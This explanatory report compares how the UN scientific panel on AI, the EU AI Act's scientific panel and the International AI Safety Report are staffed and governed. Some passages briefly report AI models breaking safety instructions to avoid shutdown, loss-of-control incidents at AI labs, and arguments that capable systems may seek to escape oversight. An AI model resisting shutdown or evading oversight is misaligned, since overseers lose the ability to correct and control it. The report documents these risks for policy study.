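The third body also coordinates the panel's secretariat, so it helped to assess the people it would later support.

Guterres then drew up his list. Under the resolution, he was to look for outstanding expertise and a mix of disciplines, sexes and countries, including countries at different levels of technological development. The limit of two members per nationality also applied to affiliations, such as universities and companies, and he couldn't choose UN employees. The resolution doesn't rank these criteria. With about 65 candidates for every seat, he must have turned down many qualified people, and outsiders can't tell why he chose one expert over another.

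The UN Secretary-General announced his nominees on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Governments had eight days to consider them before the General Assembly voted.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by a vote of 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members didn't vote. Governments voted on the list as a whole, so they couldn't reject one person without rejecting the other 39.

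### The American and Ukrainian objections

The United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, objected to the panel itself. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies, though the panel has no power to regulate.

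The American position had also hardened. In August 2025 the United States had let the Assembly create the panel by consensus, although it voted against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states at the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. In the reported remarks from February, the American representative didn't criticise any individual member or complain that the panel leaned towards one view of AI.

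Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member. Its representative said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank, which could create a conflict of interest. This slightly overstates his job at the bank, Sberbank, where he is managing director of "Human-Centric AI", according to his UN biography. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

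Other members have government ties too. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy for Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They all serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. That promise may be harder to keep for members whose governments punish dissent, since a seat on a UN panel offers little protection at home.

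### Who the 40 members are

The table uses the biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page and the UN's regional groups. The Western group includes Australia, Canada, Israel, Türkiye and the United States. The fields are approximate, because many members work in more than one. Two biographies name no employer, and the table counts both people as researchers.

| Region | Members | Women | Men | University or research institute | Company | Charity or news outlet | AI safety | Other computer science | AI for science, health or development | Ethics, policy and society |
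|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 19 | 21 | 31 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 22 | 8 | 7 |

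Three is a generous count of the panel's AI safety researchers. Bengio clearly counts, since he helps run LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. Maximilian Nickel leads alignment research, but at Meta. Lu contributes to AI safety efforts in Australia, but she works in the broader field of responsible AI. Safety researchers therefore hold too few seats to explain any lean towards AI safety on the panel.

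Four members work for large US technology companies: Nickel, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. None of them is on the panel as an American. Tadesse, an Ethiopian, runs a Microsoft lab in Kenya, and Barral is French and works in Paris.

Counting members by nationality doesn't show where they work. The panel has two American members, but six members work at universities in the United States and four at US companies, which together make up a quarter of the panel. Four of the eight Africans hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. Someone from Senegal who works at Princeton may know Senegal well, but she doesn't have to do her research with the computing power available there. The limit of two members per affiliation also had an effect, since Princeton and ETH Zurich both reached it.

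The panel's members, not Guterres, chose its co-chairs. The resolution requires one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and on 3 March 2026 the members elected Maria Ressa and Bengio, an AI safety researcher. Most of the panel's members come from other fields.

### Four months to write a report

The panel had to report by early July. It held more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in Madrid. Its members agreed on seven themes, including economics, security and human rights, and each member then chose the working group that best suited their expertise. Volunteers from every group formed a smaller team to make urgent editorial decisions. Ressa told reporters that the writing took about a month and a half, according to UN Transcripts.

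At the end, every member could approve the text or have their disagreement recorded in it, but nobody could veto it. According to Bengio, nobody asked to have a disagreement recorded.

Oweke says governments had wanted UN staff to handle only the panel's administration and logistics, and had not wanted the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to provide its secretariat. But the head of that office, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat. Three people from the UN University helped with drafting and editing, and answered to the panel on content. Nine officials from other parts of the UN acted as rapporteurs. The UN says it does not review or approve the panel's findings.

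Even so, two passages in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) favour the UN, which set up the panel. The panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. It also says that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, "may help" poorer countries. The members may well believe both claims, but the passages are closer to policy advice than the co-chairs' description of the report would suggest.

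Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund financed with technology industry money, paid for or otherwise supported the work. The report doesn't give the amounts. Spain and Costa Rica had led the negotiations on the resolution, and the April meeting took place in Madrid. At the June briefing, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for such meetings, so the panel depends on voluntary support from some of the governments it informs.

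### Catastrophic risk, present harms and development

The panel calls its report "balanced", meaning that the members evaluated the data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". The word describes how the members worked, not the mix of opinions among them.

The panel warns that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods for managing the risks, which "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It says that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that some AI models in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. It also says that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological weapons, but that scientists poorly understand how large the danger is.

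The material on present harms is more concrete. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. The panel describes a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to "come home" to it. When researchers tested software that translates into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, it turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

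The panel gives development at least as much space. It reports that AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that can cause blindness, and that the screening worked because clinics could treat the patients it found. It also says that 118 countries, most of them developing, take no part in the main international discussions on governing AI. It argues that access alone isn't enough if a country has no say over systems it can't build, inspect or adapt.

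### The Umeå criticism

On 8 July 2026, a week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the public had to take the panel's independence on trust. They said they had no evidence that anyone had captured the panel and did not doubt its members' integrity.

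They wanted the panel to publish each member's declaration of interests and the amount and conditions of each donation. They also proposed a permanent committee on conflicts of interest, with rules for when members must step aside. Some other bodies publish more than the panel does. The European Medicines Agency, for example, has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, but the UN's climate panel keeps its own confidential.

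The report's passage on open-source AI names models from Meta, Google and Sberbank, each of which employs a panel member. It also names models from many of their competitors, so it isn't obviously slanted. But readers can't find out whether those three members worked on the passage or own shares that would gain from favourable coverage.

The critics also accused the panel of understating disagreement. Its job is to document where scientists disagree as well as where they agree, but it presents the report as a "broad consensus" and says only that members need not endorse every point. The criticism is about half right. On economics, the panel sets out rival findings clearly. It cites one study that found young American workers in jobs exposed to AI had lost ground, and another that found almost no effect in Denmark. The forecasts it reports of AI's effect on growth range from tiny to enormous.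 On loss of control, it presents no comparable range of views, and readers can't tell whether all 40 members are equally worried.

Fudan University in China took the opposite view in a commentary, treating the high degree of consensus as the report's true value. Agreement among experts from so many countries is impressive given their governments' poor relations, but it would mean more if readers knew what the members had left out to reach it.

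The third charge was that the panel put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first, treated the harms of existing systems much more thinly, and so mirrored the research of some of its most prominent members. The report's structure doesn't support the claim about thin treatment. Its main chapter on evidence has eight parts:

- two on AI's growing abilities and the difficulty of testing and controlling it
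- one on the few companies and countries that build the leading models
- three on unequal access and what countries need in order to benefit
- two on present harms to public information and human rights

The charge is more accurate about the publicity. In the United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio said science couldn't guarantee that AI would not cause "catastrophic harm", and Ressa warned of risks to "our species".

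The panel's topics do overlap with its members' own work, and not only on catastrophic risk. The panel repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. It also devotes two sections to disinformation and the loss of a "shared reality", subjects on which Ressa has campaigned for years. Its figures on neglected languages come from a paper co-written by another member, Anna Korhonen, and a page on why chatbots sound confident when they are wrong draws on an article by Bernhard Schölkopf, also a member. Members seem to have written about what they knew, as one would expect when they choose their own working groups. An explanation of how the panel ranked its topics would still help.

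The critics gave too little attention to a fourth point, the panel's use of evidence. The panel warns that AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own products, but it also relies on evidence from those companies. For example, it cites Anthropic and Mozilla on how well Anthropic's Mythos model finds software flaws. Mozilla had used the model on its Firefox browser. The panel also supports one of its statements about weak methods of control with a single paper from 2015. Newer evidence supports the statement too, so it is probably right, but a scientific panel should cite that evidence.

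The critics have interests too, and they disclosed some of them. Virginia Dignum sat on the 39-member advisory body that proposed the panel, and she and Jason Tucker had also sent the UN their own ideas for its design in *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025). They are therefore unlikely to have wanted the panel to fail, though they may have preferred a different version of it. Their lab studies responsible AI and the social effects of existing systems. If a view is suspect because it matches the research of the person who holds it, their wish for more attention to present harms is suspect too.

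### What the panel has said in its defence

The panel doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the critique, but its co-chairs had answered similar questions from the European Union at the June briefing. Ressa said members updated their disclosures of interests continually, helpers had limited roles, and the panel strictly restricted access to its meetings and documents. She also said members raised any concern about undue influence openly with one another.

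These safeguards may work well, but they all operate inside the panel. Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, says several members of its community contributed to the report. They may have done routine work under the limits Ressa described. The EU had asked how the panel kept members' institutions out of its deliberations, and the panel could have answered by publishing a list of helpers and their tasks.

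Ressa said that "consensus has a cost". When 40 scientists must agree, she said, they build towards the centre, so the report is "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". But if members move towards the centre, the more sceptical ones presumably do too, and some of them might consider the report too alarming. Without recorded dissents, people outside the panel can't tell whether any do.

On the day of the appointments, Britain's representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. As of early December 2026, they appeared not to have done so. The panel's first full annual report is due in 2027.

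### What developing countries wanted

Developing countries mostly worried that the panel would neglect AI's benefits and who receives them. At the June briefing, India said that risks should not become the panel's "sole focus" and asked for equal attention to opportunities. China had earlier asked that building up countries' own AI capacity be a "core issue". According to Ressa, members from developing countries pressed hardest for the report to cover opportunities. The report's three sections on access and development suggest that they had some success.

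Other requests went beyond what the panel could do. Uruguay, speaking for the bloc of developing countries, asked what concrete recommendations the panel was considering on access to technology and on financing. The panel is not allowed to make recommendations under the resolution, which the bloc itself had negotiated.

Danish (2026), in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, made more specific requests. Danish works for the South Centre, a research organisation for developing countries, but was giving a personal view. One request was for an estimate of how much value AI companies extract from data collected in poorer countries. The report contains no such estimate, but it lists the AI supply chain, including data collection and labelling, among the subjects that need more research.

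Choosing different members wouldn't easily fix this, because the resolution tells the panel to summarise existing research, and even a panel made up entirely of Africans and Asians would have had to work from the same studies. The panel itself says that studies of AI's effects come mostly from rich countries and from work in English. About two thirds of the world's workers live in places where those findings may not apply.

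## How did AI safety researchers come to lead the EU's scientific panel?

The European Commission wanted specialists in the serious risks of general-purpose AI models, and its rules barred people who work for AI companies. This left mainly academics and researchers at non-profit institutes. The 60 experts it appointed in June 2026 then nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, both of whom come from AI safety and governance research. Most of the 60 work at universities, while at least seven, or about 12 on a looser definition, work at organisations devoted mainly to AI safety.

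### The expert group of 2018

The Commission's previous big advisory body on AI, the High-Level Expert Group of 2018, had a very different membership. Companies and business associations had nearly half of its 52 seats, with members from Google, IBM, SAP, Bosch and Airbus. Most of the other members were academics, and a few came from consumer, digital rights and trade union groups. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia.

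The group wrote ethics guidelines and recommended policies and investments. One of its members, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, attacked the guidelines in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel in April 2019. He complained that industry dominated the group and that it had only four ethicists. He had helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. The group dropped the term, and he called the result "ethics washing".

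Industry was the largest bloc but didn't have a majority, so it couldn't have removed the red lines without help from other members. Still, critics had good reason to worry, because companies were helping to write the principles that would apply to them.

Few members of the 2018 group focused on catastrophic risk. The best known of those who did was probably Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on the subject. Two academics from the group, Raja Chatila and Fredrik Heintz, also sit on the new panel.

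Business people still advise the Commission by other routes. In June 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, chose the chair of Siemens as an adviser on industrial AI, which drew complaints about a conflict of interest (Haeck, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*).

### Who could apply for the new panel

Article 68 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to set up a scientific panel to support enforcement. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules, including a cap of 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity.

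During their term, panel members can't be employed by a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rule doesn't exclude former employees, and at least two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Collin Burns's past job at Anthropic wouldn't have disqualified him from the panel.

The rule also covers only the expert's own contracts, not those between an AI company and the expert's institute, although some institutes test models for the companies that build them.

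Applications were open from 16 June to 14 September 2025. Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) listed the expertise it had in mind, including:

- testing models and assessing their risks
- ways of reducing those risks
- cybersecurity
- new systemic risks, which in the AI Act means large-scale harms from the most capable models
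- measuring the computing power used to train models

AI safety institutes routinely do much of this work, so their staff were strong candidates from the start. The Regulation itself also mentions expertise in fundamental rights, equality and particular industries.

The Commission made the final choice. It must publish each member's CV and declaration of interests, and it posts them online with the list of members. Critics of the UN panel asked for the same disclosures but didn't get them. Suitable candidates the Commission didn't choose go on a reserve list, which it can use to replace any member it dismisses.

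### What the panel can do, and how many votes it needs

The panel advises the AI Office on how to test models and which ones to classify as posing a systemic risk. National authorities can also ask for its help. Its strongest power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a model.

The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if it thinks that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if training it took more than 10^25 calculations.

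If three members believe a new model could help criminals shut down power grids, they can draft an alert on their own initiative. They would probably do so unpaid, since the Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested. The alert must identify the company and state the facts and the reasons for concern, and it needs the votes of a simple majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members.

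The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act on the alert or close it. If it wants to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model itself or ask the company to make changes. It can also designate the model as a systemic risk, which requires the company to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

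The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company. This requires the support of 20 members, a third of the panel. The member in charge of the task must show that they can't do it without the information and aren't asking for more than they need. The AI Office can refuse. If it agrees, only that member and the colleagues assigned to the task, normally two, can see what the company sends.

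The lower threshold makes sense, because a question harms a company much less than a warning that its product is dangerous. But the panel can't see a company's private documents without the Commission's help, so an expert who suspects a problem may have to persuade 30 colleagues using mostly public evidence.

### How many members come from AI safety organisations?

The answer depends on the counting rule. The strictest sensible rule counts members by their main employer, and includes only organisations that exist mainly to study or reduce severe risks from advanced AI. At least seven members qualify:

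| Organisation | Members | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn, Charlotte Stix | Testing whether models deceive people |
| METR | Michael Chen, Hjalmar Wijk | Measuring what models can do without human help |
| Alignment Research Center | Jacob Hilton | Theory of alignment |
| Center for AI Safety | Mantas Mazeika | Research and advocacy on severe risks |
| FAR.AI | Adam Gleave | Technical safety research |

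Five more members are borderline cases. Markus Anderljung (Centre for the Governance of AI), Tom David (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab), Brundage (founder of an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies) and Moës (The Future Society) work for non-profits that focus more on rules and oversight than on technical safety. Bengio helps run LawZero but is also a university professor. Including all five brings the total to 12, or 20% of the panel.

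Universities supply far more members than AI safety organisations do. The European Commission's figures don't break the members down by employer, but it says on its page about the panel that most work in academia. At least 31 of the 60 members are therefore academics, so AI safety non-profits can't have a majority. Subtracting the safety organisations' members as well leaves at most 18 from elsewhere, such as public bodies, independent research and other civil society groups. The ELLIS network, which links machine learning researchers across Europe, has ten members on the panel (ELLIS, 2026), about as many as the safety organisations.

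However, counting by employer misses the safety researchers who work at universities, including the chair. The University of Cambridge lists Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo as members from its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh studies AI risk and governance, and the other two work on testing AI systems. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced the selection of three members, including Maksym Andriushchenko, who researches AI safety. Matthias Samwald works at a medical university, but he co-led the "Safety & Security" chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to MedUni Vienna.

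Adding these five university researchers to the 12 gives 17 people close to AI safety. If they all voted together, they would need three more votes for an information request and 14 more for an alert. They could probably get the three fairly easily, but for an alert they would have to persuade many colleagues from other fields. There is no reason to expect all 17 to agree about every model.

Alessandro Abate's case is doubtful for a different reason. He is a professor at Oxford, so he counts as an academic, but he has also become the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. The Commission still listed him as a panel member in November 2026. He is independent of AI companies, as the rules require, but he now has a role inside the office that the panel is supposed to advise from outside.

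### Why the members chose these two leaders

Under the Regulation, the members recommend a chair and vice-chair by simple majority, and the Commission appoints them. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës must therefore have had support from well beyond the safety organisations, as Bengio did on the UN panel.

Both have relevant experience. Ó hÉigeartaigh used to run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival, including AI. Moës has spent years working on EU rules for AI. The members may have picked them for their views on risk, or because they knew how to run a research group and how Brussels works. The Commission hasn't published an account of the vote.

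The chair has some influence over what the panel does but cannot veto alerts. The Commission consults the chair before assigning members to a task, though the Commission makes the final decision. Three members can also ask the chair to arrange a public hearing with companies, campaigners or anyone else affected.

### The argument over national quotas

The Regulation requires the panel to have one to three members from each EU country and from each of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which follow many EU rules without belonging to the EU. At least four fifths of the panel, or 48 of 60 members, must come from these 30 countries. The Commission can leave a country out if no applicant from it is good enough, or if including one would leave a gap in the panel's expertise.

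All 27 EU countries have at least one member on the panel, as do Norway and Iceland, while Liechtenstein has none. Seven countries, including Germany, France and Poland, reached the limit of three. These countries account for 49 members. Another 11 come from elsewhere, which is one fewer than the maximum.

The best-known critic of the quotas is Zenner (2025), who runs the office of Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament. *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* gives his personal view. National governments had to approve the Regulation, and he said they used this power to force quotas on the Commission. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready to deal with the most advanced AI. He wanted the Commission to use the exception and choose the best people it could find, in Europe or abroad.

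Zenner also wanted the panel to include people who test models independently of the companies that make them, and more members in their twenties and thirties who had enough time for the work. He argued that earlier European expert groups had been full of AI generalists, with mixed results. Because top researchers often have some ties to industry, such as grants or testing contracts, he accepted members with such ties as long as enough others had none and the panel was impartial as a group.

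The Regulation justifies the quotas as a matter of "fair geographical representation", but they also have practical benefits. National authorities enforce much of the AI Act and can ask the panel for help, so they benefit if a panel member knows their country's language and institutions. An alert from the panel could also lead to restrictions on a model that people use across the EU. Governments may find such a decision easier to accept if the experts behind it don't all come from a few rich countries with famous universities.

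The quotas seem to have done less harm than Zenner feared, because they apply to members' nationality and not to where they work. Ireland's only member, Ó hÉigeartaigh, works in England, as does the only Greek member, Haris Mouratidis, whose appointment the University of Essex announced in *Essex professor chosen for AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). One of Lithuania's two seats went to Mazeika, who works for an American non-profit, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026). The Commission could meet its quotas and still appoint specialists in advanced AI, including several of the independent testers Zenner asked for.

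But this also weakens the case for the quotas. A Greek professor who has built a career in England may know little about how the authorities in Athens work. Nobody outside the Commission knows which candidates were left out because their country already had three members.

The cap on outsiders probably matters more for AI safety. Of the 12 members in the broader count, five are British, American or Canadian, and they hold five of the 11 seats that went to people from outside the 30 countries. The other seven hold only seven of the remaining 49 seats. A panel chosen without regard to nationality, as Zenner would prefer, might well have had more AI safety researchers.

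### The October meeting on loss of control

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss the loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The members also discussed how well people can monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI.

Virkkunen said the same day that the EU's existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The incidents soon tested that claim. Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had also asked both companies whether the incidents had affected the EU, in the requests for information that the panel helped with.

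One explanation for this agenda is that the incidents had really happened, and a panel on systemic risk would have been failing at its job if it had ignored them. Experts who had studied loss of control for years could also suggest useful questions quickly. This is a simpler explanation than the one that someone who distrusts AI safety researchers might give, which is that they had already steered the panel towards their favourite subject.

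At its first in-person meeting, on 23 November, the panel planned regular work on testing methods, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and social risks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control, according to the European Commission. Members could also propose topics. If loss of control crowds out manipulation and social risks over the next year, the complaint about steering will be more convincing.

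### Should people who study a risk dominate a panel about it?

The case for appointing specialists is strong when the question is technical. If the AI Office wants to know whether a test for deception works, it should ask people who have designed such tests. A panel of generalists might miss flaws in the test or rely on the company's explanation of it, and companies have far more technical staff than the AI Office. The ban on company employees makes outside specialists more important, because it excludes many of the people who know the models best.

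One problem is that someone who thinks AI could escape human control is more likely to spend a career studying the possibility than someone who finds the idea silly. The specialists may therefore worry more than the evidence justifies, or they may worry because they know the evidence better. Their employers and job titles don't show which explanation is right.

Before issuing an alert, members also have to decide how much evidence is enough and how serious a harm must be to count as a risk to the whole EU. A false alarm can cost a company a lot of money and delay a useful product, but if the panel misses a real danger, people who never used the model can get hurt. Members can't learn how to weigh one mistake against the other by testing models.

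Some panel members might approach these questions differently. Michèle Finck is a law professor, Judith Simon is a philosopher who works on the ethics of technology, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh was Slovenia's minister for digital transformation. Having so many academics from other fields protects the panel against groupthink better than if all 60 members were safety researchers. But its advice on loss of control would be easier to trust if some members had studied the subject closely and concluded that the danger was small. Members are selected for expertise and impartiality, and the rules don't require the Commission to look for people who have reached that conclusion.

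### What the Advisory Forum adds

The European Commission says it chose the 174 members of the Advisory Forum, its separate body for organised interests, from more than 700 applications. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do three organisations that write technical standards.

Members of the forum are supposed to know things the scientific panel might not. A small software firm can explain what it costs to comply with a rule, and a civil rights group can describe what happens when a faulty system rejects someone's application for benefits. The forum covers the whole AI Act, including high-risk uses such as hiring software, while the panel concentrates on general-purpose models.

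*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI's extreme risks, reports that the forum elected two co-chairs on 16 November 2026. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company, represents commercial ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës attended the same meeting, so the two bodies have at least started talking to each other.

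This arrangement avoids the main weakness of the 2018 group, in which company representatives and independent academics negotiated a single text and outsiders couldn't easily tell whose views had prevailed. Now companies can argue openly for their interests in one body, while experts who don't work for AI companies assess the risks in another.

The forum has less power than the panel, though. It gives opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them, and it can't issue alerts. If its members think the panel is exaggerating one danger or neglecting another, they can say so at a meeting or hearing and hope that the panel or the AI Office listens. The forum may also struggle to agree on what to tell them, because its 174 members often want opposite things.

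## How does the International AI Safety Report combine government nominees with independent authors?

Independent experts, mostly academics and researchers at institutes and think tanks, write the International AI Safety Report. Government nominees, mostly officials and science advisers, comment on the drafts. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, makes the final decisions on the text, so governments can't veto passages. The United States had a nominee for the 2025 edition but declined to endorse the 2026 one.

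### Britain recruits AI safety researchers

In March 2023 a British government white paper on AI barely mentioned existential risk, which it treated as high-impact but unlikely. Less than six months later, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was raising the subject in speeches. He had also announced an international AI Safety Summit and set up what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team to study and test the most advanced models.

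The taskforce's chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had called for companies to slow their race towards "God-like AI". Bengio and Paul Christiano sat on its advisory board. In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Irving had worked on making advanced AI safe, and Leung on how to govern it.

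Press critics in 2023 said people linked to effective altruism had helped change the government's mind, and that its new advisers shared one outlook. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has since argued that existential risk often "eclipsed" the harms those companies were already causing, and that this drew attention away from passing new laws and enforcing existing ones.

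The government described the taskforce's board as a mix of AI research and national security expertise. Its members included a senior doctor and the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, but its two AI researchers, Bengio and Christiano, were both worried that AI could cause a catastrophe. However, the taskforce needed people who could test advanced models, and this favoured safety researchers, as it did for the EU's panel.

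The government had also adopted much the same outlook as its recruits. Before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak wanted other nations to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm".

After the summit, Britain commissioned Bengio to produce the report and supplied the secretariat from its new institute. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term international host for the report. For the 2026 edition, nine of the 14 secretariat staff worked at the AI Security Institute and the other five at Bengio's institute, Mila.

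### Who writes, who comments and who decides

Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair decides the report's scope, picks the writers and senior advisers, and settles the final wording. The report must be neutral on policy, and the chair should draw on experts "across a breadth of views".

According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), specialists review early drafts of the parts they know about. The writers then send a combined draft to the government nominees, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups, and use the comments "where appropriate".

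Companies had no say in the interim edition of May 2024. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, explained that he had excluded them to avoid conflicts of interest, but wanted evidence from them for the next edition because they do much of the research. Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, were reviewing drafts by 2026, along with 30 civil society organisations. Five of those 30 each employed one of the report's writers, so this stage of the review was less independent than it looks from the long list of reviewers.

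The nominees sit on the Expert Advisory Panel, which Bengio chairs and which meets at least twice for each report. If a nominee objects to a passage at a meeting, Bengio and the secretariat have to look for wording the whole panel accepts. If they fail, Bengio decides. Nominees then see a near-final version and can ask for their disagreement to appear in a footnote or an appendix. They can't delete a sentence, replace a writer or stop publication. Governments have much more power over the UN climate panel, where they approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

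When the UK government announced the panel, Bengio said the countries would "all have a hand in its writing". Since October 2025 the report has described a smaller role for them, saying that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* calls the report "backed" by the panel, which means that governments nominated people to comment on it. The 2026 edition says that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of those governments or of its chair.

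### The one recorded dissenter

The interim edition ends with a section on differing views, which records only those of Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee. He thought the report's tone was "excessively negative" and could make policymakers think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted more about AI's effects on education and democracy, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

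The 2025 and 2026 editions have no such section, although the UK government's page *International AI Safety Report* (2024) still said in July 2025 that the report could note dissenting views. The other nominees may have been satisfied or may have got the changes they wanted earlier, and some may have preferred not to disagree in public on their government's behalf. The editions don't publish the panel's comments, so outsiders can't tell which explanations apply.

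### How the wording on loss of control changed

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) treats loss of control as one of its most contested risks. It reports that some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserved attention because the outcome could be so severe.

The 2025 edition then gave evidence on each side. As AI takes on harder tasks, people may find it harder to judge whether it has done them properly, and may reward bad behaviour by mistake. On the other hand, training with human feedback had already made AI models much less likely to produce offensive text. Some mathematical models suggested that most goals would give a capable system a reason to escape oversight, since an overseer might interfere with the goal. But the edition pointed out that key mathematical models wrongly assume a system is equally likely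 to learn any goal that fits its training.

The main passage on the debate in the 2026 edition describes two groups instead of three: those who think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, and those who don't, because they believe either that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The passage cites six works for the first view and four for the second, and concludes that the risk has "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

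The 2025 International AI Safety Report said experts agreed that existing systems were "not capable of undermining human control". The 2026 edition said systems showed "early signs" of the relevant abilities, though not at levels that would let them escape control. It also made explicit that, besides the ability to undermine control and a tendency to use it, a system would need an environment that gave it the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or permission to run code.

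Neither edition says how many experts hold each view. "Some" could mean one in 20 or half of them. Under its rules, the report should explain where and why experts disagree, and it does this well, but a minister also needs to know whether the sceptics are a small minority or a large one. Without a number, readers can't tell whether the passage gives the two sides fair weight or creates a false balance.

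### Officials on the panel, researchers on the writing team

The table sorts people by the employer listed in each edition and leaves out Bengio and the senior advisers. The nominees' names come from the January 2025 edition.

| Main employer | Nominees, 2025 | Writers, 2025 | Writers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, public agency or international organisation | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Government science adviser or advisory body | 5 | 0 | 0 |
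| University or research institute | 8 | 20 | 18 |
| Non-profit, think tank or innovation centre | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| Company | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 2 |
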